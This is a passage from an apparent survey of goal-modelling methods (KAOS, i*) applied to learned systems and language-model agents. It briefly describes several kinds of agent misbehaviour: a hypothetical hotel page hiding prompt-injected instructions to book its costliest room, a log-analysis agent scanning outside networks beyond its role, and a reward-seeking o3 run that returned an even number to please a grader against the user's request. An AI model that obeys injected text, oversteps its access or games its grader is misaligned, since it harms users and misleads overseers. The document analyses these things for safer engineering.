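1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0011

or 11 times in 10,000 encounters. The goal fails by a wide margin, and better brakes would not help, because the detector accounts for 10 of the 11 failures.

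The carmaker adds a second sensor that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and makes the car brake if either device reports somebody. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 time in 100,000. The car now fails with probability

1 − 0.99999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00011

or 1.1 times in 10,000, which meets the target. A sensor ten times worse than the detector has been enough to rescue the goal, though the car will probably also make more unnecessary stops.

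Now suppose that 1 encounter in 100 takes place in fog, and that fog affects both devices. Their overall rates stay exactly the same, but many of their misses now fall on the same days:

| Per 10,000 encounters | In fog (100) | In clear weather (9,900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Second sensor misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both miss | 4 | about 0.01 | about 4 |

The second sensor misses half of the pedestrians in fog, so it also misses about 4 of the 8 that the detector misses there. Those 4 misses and 1 brake failure add up to about 5 failures in 10,000 encounters, two and a half times the target. An analyst could not calculate this from the two miss rates alone. A goal model makes the problem easier to see if the analyst draws fog as an obstacle under both detection goals.

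Backups can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Berry describes several programs at his son's company that detect a medical condition. None finds more than half of the cases, but they mostly find different ones, so he recommends running all of them and combining the results.

The carmaker needs to know how often the second sensor catches the pedestrians that the detector misses. The brakes account for half of the failures the target allows, so the two devices may both miss the same pedestrian at most about once in 10,000 encounters. The second sensor therefore has to catch at least 9 of every 10 pedestrians that the detector misses. A sensor that caught exactly 9 in 10 would have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so engineers would want to see at least 29 catches without a miss. They would need roughly 29,000 encounters to collect 29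 detector misses, and fog would have to be as common in those encounters as it is on the road.

### When a possible behaviour is not the one learned

KAOS analysts check whether a goal is realizable before they assign it, and Letier and van Lamsweerde's five causes of unrealizability all apply to learned components. One cause is lack of monitorability. Training cannot make a camera see a child behind a parked van, so if a goal requires this, engineers need to add another sensor or make the car drive more slowly. Another cause is lack of controllability. A detector can send a signal but cannot stop the car, so the goal assigned to it can't go beyond sending the signal.

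External unachievability occurs when a pedestrian steps off the kerb within the car's stopping distance, where neither a trained braking controller nor a hand-written one can stop in time. Unbounded achievement is also a problem, because a detector could satisfy a goal with no deadline by reporting every pedestrian after the car had passed.

Goals that refer to the future are slightly different in practice. Suppose the goal is to slow down whenever a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Neither kind of controller can strictly realize this goal, since both would have to know what the pedestrian will do. But a trained controller might predict it fairly well from how people stand and where they look. A goal counts as realizable only if the controller can always meet it, so an analyst would have to replace the strict goal with one that sets a required success rate.

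These five causes concern the wording of the goal and the component's connections to its surroundings, and training changes neither. They do not cover whether the component has learned the right behaviour. A goal is realizable if some suitable behaviour exists, and a programmer who knows that behaviour can write it down. Training instead selects one of the network's many possible behaviours by how well it scores on the examples. Two behaviours can score equally well on the examples and still differ on a foggy road.

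REAL's test with children is a clear example of a failure that none of the five causes explains. After further training, the network detected the children it had previously missed, although its design and camera had not changed. Suitable behaviour had therefore been possible from the start, at least in those scenarios. Adding a sensor or rewording the goal might have helped, but the network mainly needed different training.

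Hand-written programs can also fail to meet realizable goals, because programmers make mistakes. But a network has no faulty line of code to find, and engineers may not know whether a network can meet the goal until they have trained and tested one.

One response is to record this uncertainty in the goal model. Yamani and colleagues describe a method that Ishikawa and Matsuno published in 2020. Every goal starts with the label "feasibility unknown", which experiments then change to "validated" or "invalidated". The new label applies only to the conditions the experiments covered. Two years of data would have validated the sunlight forecast for the first city, but engineers who moved the project to Najran would have had to set the label back to "unknown".

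## The dispute over treating learned systems as intentional actors (2023–2024)

KAOS analysts can make a pedestrian detector responsible for a goal without deciding whether the detector itself has goals. In i*, every actor has its own goals, so the analyst has to decide whether a learned component is an actor. Eric Yu argued in 2023 and 2024 that it is, and proposed additions to i* that would let the diagrams represent learning. At a workshop in October 2024, a panel that included Yu discussed reasons to doubt this.

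### One kind of actor for people and machines

Yu's first argument is that analysts should not decide too early what to automate. In an example Yu gave in 2023, someone who wants dinner can cook it herself, give a cook a recipe to follow (a task dependency) or leave everything to a personal chef (a goal dependency). The chef might turn out to be a robot, or a phone app that runs the devices in her kitchen. An analyst who draws the chef as an actor can work out what the diner needs from the chef before deciding whether it will be a person, a robot or an app. If people and software had different symbols, the analyst would have to choose between them before drawing the chef.

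This is a good reason to use a neutral symbol, but not to give it goals. Yu acknowledged that older diagrams of processes and objects are neutral in the same way, and so are KAOS agents.

The second argument, which does concern goals, comes from Yu's chapter *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* (2024). It describes a progression in how analysts model systems. A process diagram lets the analyst see the whole process and rearrange any part of it. In an object-oriented design, each object keeps its own data and makes local decisions, but the reasons for those decisions stay in the designers' heads. An i* diagram shows each actor's own reasons. Yu thought this suited AI systems, which can increasingly do what people expect without anyone specifying every interaction. For very flexible systems, he wrote, a detailed specification of behaviour "may not be possible or necessary". *Agency as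 a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly argues that, across computing, most earlier abstractions place goals, initiative and control outside the program, so they do not suit a program that starts actions itself and pursues goals that may be vague or conflicting.

It is easier to accept that specifying a learned system is not possible than that it is not necessary. Nobody can write rules for recognising a stop sign, but Berry still wanted acceptable values for recall and precision. Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that AI agents that write software need detailed requirements in advance, whereas expert programmers can often manage without them. An analyst who uses a goal dependency can leave the method open, but still has to say how to recognise success.

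### Links for learning and development

Yu's main example in 2024 is a wellness app that advises its user on diet and exercise. It uses her health records and live data from her phone and wearable devices, and adapts to her inclinations. It also keeps her doctors informed, and her insurer rewards her for avoiding expensive procedures.

The original i* could represent the app's goals and dependencies, but not how the app came to behave as it does, so Yu proposed two links. "A DEVELOPS-THRU B" means that A gains abilities through B's efforts, by way of explicit knowledge such as code or instructions. "A LEARNS-THRU B" means that B contributes to what A learns from examples or experience. Both links also apply to people. In Yu's terms, someone who follows a written exercise plan has developed, while someone who gradually formed a habit of working out has learned.

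The app's reminders to get moving use both links. The Reminding role learns through a machine-learning process that uses the user's past activity, and it develops through the company's programmers, who depend on health experts for advice on what kind of nudge works. If the reminders fail, the analyst can follow the links back to check whether the data or the advice is at fault. Since both ends of a link are actors with interests, the analyst can also ask which of them should make a particular choice. Yu noted that an app that infers preferences automatically may be simpler to use but leave the user feeling less in control.

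The links record where the app's behaviour came from, but not what the app learned. Yu deliberately left the method of learning open. To trace a success or failure, analysts would still have to draw ordinary dependencies next to the links. He postponed the question of whether the links themselves should support such reasoning.

Another addition lets an actor consist of several other actors. The user might have one role called StayingHealthy and another called BecomingWealthy. A mid-afternoon reminder to take a walk serves StayingHealthy but may interfere with BecomingWealthy. An analyst who drew the user as a single actor could easily record that the app serves the user and miss the conflict. Yu also foresaw that an app might distinguish between these identities and target them selectively.

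In i*, a role was already separate from the agent that plays it. Yu applied this distinction to AI by treating the role as what people expect and the agent as what they get. For example, a user once had to log her own exercise, but an app with sensors can now play that role. He suggested testing whether an app or another person would be better at nudging her, since the answer may depend on the context. He expected that AI systems, many of which are probabilistic, would not completely fulfil their roles, much as people often don't. If the analyst draws the role and the agent as parts of one composite actor, the shortfall appears as an unsatisfied dependency.

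Yu called his proposal a first step. He had not yet designed or tested a notation, and he listed the difficulty of learning one among the open problems. The experiment with ARMOR suggests that this difficulty could be serious, because experts who confuse a goal with a requirement may also confuse learning with development.

### Whether a trained model embodies its designers' intentions

Yu wrote that analysts attribute goals to machines because machines "embody design intents and rationales". This reason is surprising, because an i* actor is meant to be a description from outside. Dennett's test is whether the description predicts behaviour, whatever the designers intended. Hand-written software usually behaves as its designers intended.

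Training can separate them. Suppose the company wants its wellness app to make the user more active. It trains the app to send one reminder a day, at the time when a walk most often follows. The user nearly always walks to lunch at 12:30, so the figures might look like this:

| Time of reminder | Days with a walk, if the app sends the reminder | Days with a walk, if it does not | Effect of the reminder |
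|---|---|---|---|
| 12:25 | 90% | 90% | None |
| 15:00 | 30% | 10% | 20 percentage points |

Only the reminder at 15:00 makes her more active, but the one at 12:25 scores three times as high, so the training selects 12:25. An analyst who inferred the app's goal from the company's intentions would expect the app to send the reminder at 15:00.

The app still embodies a design decision, because somebody chose the measure, but nobody chose 12:25 itself, and there is no design rationale for it.

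Yu seems to have noticed part of this problem. Later in the chapter, he writes that AI systems learn from people and so "will embody human biases and emotions". Designers rarely intend a bias, so a system can evidently embody things nobody intended. However, he does not revise his reason for attributing goals to machines.

Distinguishing roles from agents helps with the first half of the difficulty. The company's intention to make the user more active belongs to the Reminding role as an assigned goal. The analyst can then draw the trained app as the agent playing that role without claiming that the app has the same goal.

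The second half of the dispute is about what to write inside the agent. If the analyst records only that the app falls short of its role, an app that sends reminders at random looks much the same as one that always sends them at 12:25. An engineer might order more training for either app. More training on the same measure would probably make the random app send its reminders at 12:25 too, and leave the other app unchanged.

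In i*, an agent can also have goals that differ from those of its role, like the software designers who preferred state-of-the-art designs to what the customer had asked for. The analyst could therefore attribute to the app the goal of sending reminders when the user is likely to walk. The analyst can test this by checking whether the retrained app moves its reminder to about 12:55 if the user starts going to lunch at 13:00. But no designer intended this goal, so the support for it comes from watching the app. The distinction between role and agent therefore works for learned systems only if analysts infer the agent's goals from evidence about its behaviour, such as the evidence researchers have begun to collect from trained models.

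### The 2024 panel and its doubts

*Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the panel discussion held at the iStar workshop in Pittsburgh on 28 October 2024. GORE stands for goal-oriented requirements engineering. The panelists were Travis Breaux, Giancarlo Guizzardi and Yu, but the summary does not attribute any view to a named panelist.

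The panel accepted that people's goals matter for learned systems as much as for any other. Its example was a blind audition, where the purpose is to judge how well musicians play, so their age and gender are irrelevant. Likewise, a team training a model must know the model's purpose before deciding which features of the data to use.

The doubts concerned the system's own goals. The first was that an artificial agent may seem to reason as people do without being able to. This doubt is weaker now, because models have become much better at reasoning since 2024. The second was that people tend to see agency where there is none, which the panel compared to seeing faces in things. Better reasoning does not remove this risk, since a system can solve hard problems without having the goal an observer attributes to it.

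The i* notation does little to prevent this mistake. *Using iStar to Describe Human-robot Collaborations* (Jesus Raja and Daun, 2024), from the same workshop, compares how two teams of robotics students modelled one workstation, where a person and a robot assemble toy cars. The first team included safety in the goals and tasks of the engineer, the robot and the monitoring equipment. The second drew separate actors called "Safety System" and "Collaboration". Jesus Raja and Daun considered both models successful, and they had not told the students what the models were for. But it makes little sense to ask what "Collaboration" would do if the robot jammed. The second model also requires a gripper without sharp edges, which somebody has to make or buy. Putting such a requirement under "Safety System" can give the impression that somebody is already responsible for it.

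### AI systems as tools

The panel's summary suggests that it is perhaps better to see AI systems as tools. This view directs attention to the people around the system, including those who want something from it and those who must check its output.

A model of a telecommunications call centre shows how much analysts can learn this way. In *i\* Meets AI*, Sutcliffe (2023) described a company that had trained a classifier on call data to identify dissatisfied customers and underperforming staff. By tracing the dependencies between the training data and the classifier's output, he found several possible sources of bias. For example, staff could look inefficient because their shifts fell in the busy mid-morning period. Small companies might call more often and be less satisfied, whoever answered the phone, because they had no experts of their own.

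Sutcliffe proposed monitoring whether the staff the classifier singled out differed from other staff in age, gender or ethnicity. Software engineers would build the monitor, and data analysts would set its limits. A serious violation would stop the system. He drew the classifier as an i* agent, but none of these findings depends on giving it a goal. He could probably have found the same biases if he had drawn it as a tool.

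The people behind a tool may also have goals they do not admit to. In *Towards use of i*, to addressing AI Alignment*, Gross (2023) wanted to use i* to uncover the hidden motives of powerful parties who promote AI, rather than to describe the AI's own goals. He took an example from the urban planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. A Danish mayor and his planners justified the site of a bus terminal by saying it would keep transfer times short, but they had planned the transport system to justify that site. An analyst who kept asking "why?" might have discovered this, though Gross conceded that a modelling technique alone may not overcome deliberate concealment.

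If the wellness app discouraged its user from seeking expensive treatment, the same question could lead an analyst to the insurer. An analyst who attributed that goal to the app might not ask who saved money.

Calling the app a tool also makes it easier to keep track of legal accountability. The panel noted that the law of personhood, which concerns who can hold rights and duties, does not apply to machines. It contrasted this with the law of agency, which concerns when one party is answerable for what another does on its behalf, and left open how the law would assign accountability for AI systems. In an i* diagram, a doctor might depend on the app to report a dangerous change in a patient's condition. If the chain of dependencies stopped at the app, there would be nobody to hold accountable when the report failed to arrive, so the analyst would need to continue the chain to the company that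 runs the app.

But calling a system a "tool" can hide decisions that it makes for its user. In one of the panel's examples, an AI system produces a travel plan that leaves no time to get from one place to the next. If the system is just a tool, the traveller's instruction looks incomplete, and she should write a better one. In Yu's description, she depends on the system for the goal of a workable trip, so its designers have to find out what travellers need but do not think to mention, and test for it. That description leads to the better design question here, and it also fits the wellness app more naturally, since the app decides for itself when to interrupt its user.

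### How much freedom to give each actor

The panel was sceptical about granting autonomy to AI. One reply was that requirements engineers should decide how much freedom each actor gets, human or not. They can do this without first agreeing on whether the app is really an agent, and they can already record their decisions in i*. The user could leave the timing of reminders to the app, which would be a goal dependency. She could rely on it to alert her doctor under fixed conditions, which would be a task dependency. She could also forbid it to send anything to her insurer without her consent.

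Recording a limit in the diagram does not make a learned system respect it. Training may teach the system to do so in most cases, but the designers cannot inspect it to make sure. Breaux and Singhal suggest that written requirements could become a contract between a developer and an AI agent, but only if they lead to guarantees about the software's behaviour.

Designers can get a firmer guarantee by restricting what the trained model can observe and control. If the model has no connection to the insurer, it cannot send data there directly, whatever it has learned. A limit of three reminders a day will hold if separate code counts the reminders and blocks any after the third.

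## Goal models for agents built on language models (from 2025)

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry out a request. The model is a learned component, like the pedestrian detector and the wellness app, but people instruct it in ordinary sentences, many of which look like the goals in a KAOS or i* diagram. Since 2025, several research groups have disagreed about whether goal models can help engineers write these sentences.

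### Prompts as statements of assigned goals

Suppose a company builds an agent to book business travel. Its developers write a system prompt, a text that the model receives with every request. In it, they might instruct the model to act as a travel assistant, keep to the budget and never reveal passport numbers. The traveller then types a request. Tool descriptions list what the model can have the surrounding program do, such as search for trains or make a payment. Ordinary code enforces the permissions that determine which of these actions are carried out.

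The program sends the text to the model, and the model returns an action. If the permissions allow the action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This continues until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

A system prompt mostly states assigned goals. "Keep to the budget," for example, remains a duty even if the agent overspends. The prompt is also stored text that the model receives before each choice, so it resembles the implemented goals in belief-desire-intention programs. Programmers wrote the link from goal to action in those programs, but a language-model agent learns it in training. Changing a sentence in the prompt usually changes the behaviour, but nobody can predict exactly how from the wording.

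A practitioner interviewed for *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) described a log-analysis agent whose prompt cast it as an "analyst". The agent took this role too literally and began writing scripts to scan network addresses outside the organisation. The practitioner proposed completely rewriting the prompt. A better prompt would probably make such scans rarer, but blocking the scripts' access to outside networks would prevent the scans however the model interpreted its role.

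Practitioners disagree about what kind of document a prompt is. One interviewee considered it a requirements decision and another a technical adjustment. It can reasonably be called both, because it states what the agent should do and is also part of the finished program. Engineers can compare hand-written code with a separate specification, but participants told Cannavale and colleagues that the system prompt often replaces that specification, which leaves nothing to check the prompt against.

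### Whether the older methods carry over

Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each. They used the interviews to build a theory of how teams arrive at requirements for agents, called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD). A team decides roughly what it needs, builds a first version, watches what the agent does and revises what it asks for. The requirement starts as a description of the system and becomes a set of criteria for judging behaviour, such as difficult cases the agent has to pass. For example, one team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement to avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. On one small project, though, the team wrote a simple specification at the start that proved largely right.

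The researchers keep the word "agent" from KAOS and Tropos but treat the engineering problem as new. They say the older methods assume rational agents that pursue explicit goals through deliberate plans, with reasoning that engineers wrote by hand. This description fits the programs that Tropos produces, but not KAOS, in which analysts assign goals to nurses and radio operators, whose reasoning nobody wrote. It fits i* even less well, since Yu warned analysts not to rule out any behaviour.

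The interviews show how teams work now, but not whether a goal model would have helped them. It might have helped in the log-analysis case, because an analyst who listed everything the agent could control would have found the scripts and could have asked what they could reach. Cannavale and colleagues also relied entirely on what participants told them, without examining any prompts or test suites, and only six participants checked the finished theory. They expect the theory to fit safety-critical work less well, because teams there have to specify more in advance.

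In *4D-ARE*, Bo Yu and Lei Zhao of Tencent (2026) want to adapt the older methods and give three reasons why they cannot be used unchanged. The older methods assume that agents behave consistently, treat obstacles as exceptions when a language-model agent needs prohibitions as primary constraints, and produce specifications for code when an agent needs a prompt. The first two reasons are weak, because a KAOS agent may choose among several permitted actions and KAOS has included Avoid goals from early on. The third is more important, because a goal model is of little use to an agent's developers unless they can turn it into text that the language model will follow.

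4D-ARE is a way of doing this for agents that explain business results. It began when a bank's agent was asked why one region had met only 80% of its target. The agent repeated the figure, listed some others and advised the team to improve them. With 4D-ARE, analysts ask experts what they look at in four areas: results, the actions behind them, the resources that support those actions, and long-term conditions such as competition. The analysts then record which causes to check, where to find the data, when the agent may recommend something and what it must never do. This becomes a system prompt, which for the bank was about 200 lines long.

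Yu and Zhao compared this prompt with a general instruction to help managers understand performance, using 20 questions:

| Average per answer | General instruction | 4D-ARE prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered, out of four | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Causes identified | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Specific recommendations | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Prohibited statements | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The two researchers wrote the questions, and one person did the counting. The prompt told the agent to go through the four areas, so the first row shows mainly that the agent followed instructions. Any other detailed prompt might have worked as well, even one not based on a goal model. The causes also came from the bank's experts, so the agent's explanations can be only as good as the experts' beliefs.

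The last row is the most useful. With the general instruction, the agent made statements that the bank's policy did not allow, such as a suggestion to reassign underperforming staff. Yu and Zhao write that explicit prohibitions eliminated these violations, but an average of 0.1 over 20 answers means that about two remained. A prohibition in a prompt therefore seems fairly reliable, but it is still a goal that can fail, and it needs its own obstacle analysis. 4D-ARE instead converts obstacles into prohibitions, which leaves out most of the ways KAOS analysts resolve them, such as giving the job to another agent or removing the cause.

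*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) applies i*, with few changes, to ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for running language-model agents. Yijun Yu, of the Open University, is not the Eric Yu who developed i*. The model has five actors: the user, the operator, the agent system, the language model provider and the tool provider. The paper uses a method from 2004 to find tasks that serve an ordinary goal and also affect a softgoal. For example, calling the language model helps answer the user, but it also affects security, cost, reliability and the operator's ability to see what is going on. Such tasks matter because programmers tend to scatter the code for these softgoals throughout a program.

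The diagram contained 28 overlaps of this kind. Yijun Yu then searched ZeroClaw's 200 source files for the corresponding code. Three pieces of code limited how often the agent could act, and three others kept it inside its permitted folders, each in a different way. A programmer who fixed one folder check could easily leave the same flaw in the other two. In a small reconstruction, one shared component and eight one-line annotations replaced about 195 lines of rate-limiting code.

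The counts of affected files are less reliable, because they come from keyword searches. An inspection of 19 of the 68 files that seemed to contain folder checks found that only 32% did, which reduces the estimate to about 22. Yijun Yu also used the goal model to identify two protections listed as absent from ZeroClaw. One is a full record of the agent's actions. The other is a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the language model in text that it will read. But Yu also mentions that the latest version had added defences against prompt injection, so "absent" here may only mean that they were not in a separate module. The study covered only ZeroClaw.

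This is still the clearest case of an older method working on a language-model agent, and it worked because it analysed the program around the model. The diagram shows the language model as an outside provider of reasoning. None of the findings depends on what goals the model has, or even on whether it is a learned component.

### One trip, two dependencies

An example shows what an i* or KAOS analysis adds when the language model's choices matter. A traveller relies on an agent to book a trip to Lyon, where she has a meeting at 14:00 on Tuesday. She needs a hotel for one night and can spend at most €600.

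In a goal dependency, the user relies on the agent for a suitable trip that costs no more than €600. In a task dependency, the agent must find direct trains that arrive by 13:00, pick the cheapest refundable ticket, find a hotel within a kilometre of the meeting, show her the total, and pay once she approves.

| Decision | Goal dependency | Task dependency |
|---|---|---|
| How to travel | The agent chooses | Direct train |
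| What makes a trip suitable | The agent works it out | The traveller has set the arrival time, ticket type and distance |
| When to pay | The agent chooses | After the traveller approves |
| What to do if nothing fits | The agent tries another way | The agent reports back |
| How to search and fill in forms | The agent chooses | The agent chooses |

To find obstacles to the goal dependency, the analyst negates the goal, so that the trip either costs more than €600 or is unsuitable. The agent might find a flight for €420 and a hotel for €150, a total of €570, but overlook €45 for luggage and €6 in tourist tax, which bring the total to €621. It might buy the flight first, on a non-refundable ticket, and then discover that the cheapest remaining hotel costs €210. It might pick a flight that lands at 13:40, which is before the meeting but too late to reach it on time. Since the goal has no deadline,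 it might wait for a lower price until every seat has gone.

The task dependency removes most of these obstacles but creates others. There may be no direct train that arrives by 13:00, in which case the traveller's own steps are at fault. The price may rise between her approval and the payment. She may approve the total without looking at it, especially if the agent has been right the last ten times. The task dependency returns to the traveller much of the work of noticing problems, which the agent has to do in the goal dependency.

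One obstacle that applies to both is that a dishonest hotel could hide a sentence on its website telling any agent that reads the page to book its most expensive room. KAOS analysts would treat the hotel as an attacker whose anti-goal is to get more money from guests, then look for other ways it could do so, such as fake reviews.

The analyst next has to decide who is responsible for the budget. The language model can add up prices, but nobody can prove that it always will. The code that handles payments is a better candidate, because it observes every charge and can refuse it. It cannot observe a luggage fee that the traveller pays later at the airport. The analyst can therefore split the goal:

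payments ≤ €550, later fees ≤ €50 ⊢ total ≤ €600

The payment code can realize the first part. The second part is an assumption about airlines and hotels that somebody has to check.

This keeps the agent within budget but can leave the traveller with an incomplete trip. Suppose the agent has paid €420 for the flight and now tries to book the hotel for €150. The payment code rejects the booking because the total of €570 exceeds the €550 budget, and the traveller has a flight but no hotel. The payment code should instead accept only a complete trip and check the total before paying for any of it. Whether the trip suits the traveller still depends on the model and on her approval, and the developers can only estimate by testing how often it will.

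In KAOS terms, a goal assigned to the payment code is a requirement in the full sense, while a goal assigned to the language model is closer to an expectation, like a goal assigned to a nurse. This is true in practice even though both goals are formally requirements, because the whole agent is software under development. Analysts would benefit from drawing the code and the model as separate agents.

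The example also shows that the wording of a prompt does not determine how much freedom an agent has. If the agent can pay for anything without the traveller's approval, it can do whatever it could have done under a goal dependency, even if she has written out every step and believes that she has a task dependency. Only its training and the prompt hold it to her steps.

### Who may decide what

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, object that teams put decisions about an agent's freedom in prompts, tool descriptions and settings, where the people affected are unlikely to review them. They propose two documents. In the first, a team must justify using an agent at all against six criteria. One is a measurable advantage over a simpler method, with a threshold the team sets in advance. A proposed agent for reviewing program code fails four of the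 six, so they recommend a language model that only drafts comments.

The second document sets out what the agent may do, sorting its actions into three tiers. Arora and colleagues' main example is an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital. It may read a patient's chart without asking. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It must never sign a discharge order, whatever anyone tells it. Similarly, the travel agent could search freely, pay only with approval, and never cancel a booking it did not make. The document also has to state when the agent must stop. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is itself a decision about requirements.

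Arora and colleagues write that i* and KAOS have no constructs for tiered permissions, approvals, memory or whether an action can be undone. This is only partly true of KAOS, because an analyst can make approval a required precondition for paying and write a prohibition as an Avoid goal. But neither method has a standard way to record how long an agent may remember a passport number, or whether a ticket is refundable. In the travel example, the traveller loses a few minutes to a mistake if the ticket is refundable and €420 if it is not. They consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two examples, but have not yet tried the documents on a real system.

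These methods all require someone to think about the choices in advance. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* that traditional goal models fail here because agents receive requests that no analyst foresaw. For example, a system built from a goal model for selling meals cannot handle a customer who wants a gift card. The researchers propose letting the agent refine goals while it runs.

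They built a phone assistant called Fairy on this principle. It divides a request into tasks for particular apps, each task into goals within the app, and each goal into taps and typing. They also borrowed the KAOS terms "requirement" and "expectation" but changed their meanings. A subgoal is a requirement if the agent can carry it out as it stands. It is an expectation if information is missing or there are several ways to satisfy it, so the agent has to stop and ask. If the user wants a hamburger and the screen shows several, Fairy asks which one, whereas an agent intent on finishing the task would just pick one.

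This rule would turn much of the traveller's goal dependency into something like a softgoal dependency, where the agent proposes options and she chooses. She would then have avoided the 13:40 flight if she had noticed the time. If the rule were applied strictly, she would also have to choose the train, seat, hotel and room, and she might find it quicker to book the trip herself.

Sun and colleagues report that Fairy completed what users asked for at a rate 33.7% higher than the best rival's. They tested this on tasks they had designed to be complex and ambiguous, and a language model did the scoring. An agent that asks questions should do well on ambiguous tasks, so the result is stronger evidence for asking questions than for goal refinement itself. In controlled experiments, they also found that refinement at run time made the subgoals more accurate.

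In KAOS, an analyst can check a refinement before anybody relies on it, but that check is lost when refinement moves into the running program. In Fairy, a language model produces the subgoals and also judges whether the request is clear. If it wrongly judges a request for a hamburger to be clear, it is unlikely to ask which one the user wants. The developers supply rules and background knowledge to limit such errors, but the model still has to apply them.

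### A score for handing over control

Another approach is to set a numerical limit in advance at which the agent must hand over to a person. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, added such limits to KAOS obstacle analysis. Their example is an agent that looks after an elderly person and gives reminders about medicine. The agent acts normally while a score is low, becomes more cautious at 0.6, and calls a person at a higher, critical level. The score is

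min(1, P × S / T)

P rises with each reminder the agent gives and equals 0.1 × e^(0.15n) after n reminders. S measures how slowly and unwillingly the person responds. T is the person's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls over time.

Suppose the resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, and occasionally refuses or gives up, so S is 1.58. The score is about 0.27 after two reminders, with trust at 0.8, and about 0.56 after five, with trust at 0.6. A sixth reminder would raise it to about 0.65 even if trust fell no further, and the agent would have to change its approach.

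The researchers define their "regret" score as a comparison between what the agent did and a better action it could have taken, but the formula contains no alternative action. It measures how much the agent has been bothering somebody, which may be a useful warning sign in elderly care but isn't regret as they define it.

The method was tested in 100 simulated runs. When a sensor froze, 96% of runs ended in an undetected failure if the agent relied only on unexpected sensor readings, and none did with the full method. The comparison favoured the full method, because a method that relies on a sensor can hardly succeed when the sensor is stuck, and the simulation created friction with the user in about 70% of steps, which raised the score without any sensor.

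A second test used AgentHarm, a collection of tasks in which an agent could cause harm with its tools. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the score to recorded runs of 208 scenarios on seven language models. One model's refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9% and another's from 95.5% to 100%. The other five had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, and their rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They concluded that the method strengthens a model's safety training but cannot replace it.

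Even the two improvements are doubtful evidence. The researchers entered a severity in place of a slow response, and this severity depended on the type of harm, for instance 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. If nothing else raises the score, a cybercrime task then reaches 0.6 at the second use of a tool and a copyright task only at the seventh. The benchmark had already labelled each task by type of harm, but an agent in use would have to recognise for itself that a request was a cybercrime, which is the difficult part. The figures for the five weaker models are also uncertain, because the researchers sent them the tasks as plain chat messages and searched the replies for words of refusal. A model that answered that it had no such tool was therefore counted as having complied.

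### How much of this work researchers have evaluated

Requirements are the least studied part of building these agents. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that 26 dealt with requirements and 215 with testing. They count 20 of the 26 contributions as directly evaluated, but an evaluation may cover only one step. For example, showing that a program enforces a rule does not show that the rule was the right one. None of the 26 reached the evidence grade that the survey calls E4, while nine of the 54 contributions on maintenance did. Ge and colleagues found little evidence on how teams settle conflicts between stakeholders or keep requirements up to date across successive versions.

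Assigning responsibility is the part of goal modelling that transfers most reliably to language models, because it needs only a list of what each component can observe and control. Engineers can draw up such a list for a language model as easily as for a nurse. Limits on discretion also transfer if ordinary code enforces them. Ge and colleagues describe one such limit, code that holds back a bonus payment until the agent has named the employee, the amount and the reason. Its developers tested it in simulated office tasks. The three tiers of authority and the score for handing over control are still proposals, because nobody has shown that they make a working agent safer.

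Dependencies are also useful for describing what people want from language-model agents and how much they leave to them. Drawing these dependencies can also reveal faults in the surrounding program, as it did with ZeroClaw. They are much less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

Obstacle analysis needs no change in its logic, and developers of newer methods are rediscovering parts of it. Doshi and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, start from what people could lose through an agent's actions and work back to rules. For a calendar agent, the possible loss of privacy leads to a rule about what it may put in an email. The teams in the BARD interviews found many of their requirements only after an agent had failed, much as engineers do with REAL. They could plausibly have found some earlier by negating goals, but none of these studies compared the two approaches. A fair test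 would have two groups of developers specify the same agent, with only one group using a goal model, and count each resulting agent's failures on requests that neither group had seen.

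## Testing which goals a trained model has (2022–2026)

If the travel agent books a suitable trip within budget in every test, its developers have good evidence that it will do so again in similar cases. They still do not know whether "find the traveller a suitable trip" best describes what training has produced, because another goal may lead to the same bookings in every test and different ones later.

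*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a computer game. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level. As long as the coin is on the right, "get the coin" and "run right" predict the same behaviour.

### When two goals pass the same tests

Write A(g, x) for the set of actions that satisfy goal g on input x. Two goals g and h are indistinguishable on a set of tests T if

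A(g, x) = A(h, x) for every x in T

Whatever the model does in these tests is equally good evidence for both goals. Running more of them gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds, but it does not help distinguish between the goals. Only inputs where the two sets of actions differ can do that, and the clearest evidence comes from inputs where the sets have no action in common.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, one rival to the assigned goal is always available. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring outputs become more likely. "Satisfy the user" and "satisfy the grader" often agree, but not always:

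| Input | What satisfies the user | What satisfies the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function, with tests that check it thoroughly | A function that works | A function that works |
| Solve an equation, with the correct answer on file | The correct answer | The correct answer |
| Write a function, with tests that try only three inputs | A function that works | Any function that gets those three inputs right |
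| Return a random odd number, with a stray note that the grader rewards even ones | An odd number | An even number |

The last row comes from an actual test. A version of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the user's request and returned 4.

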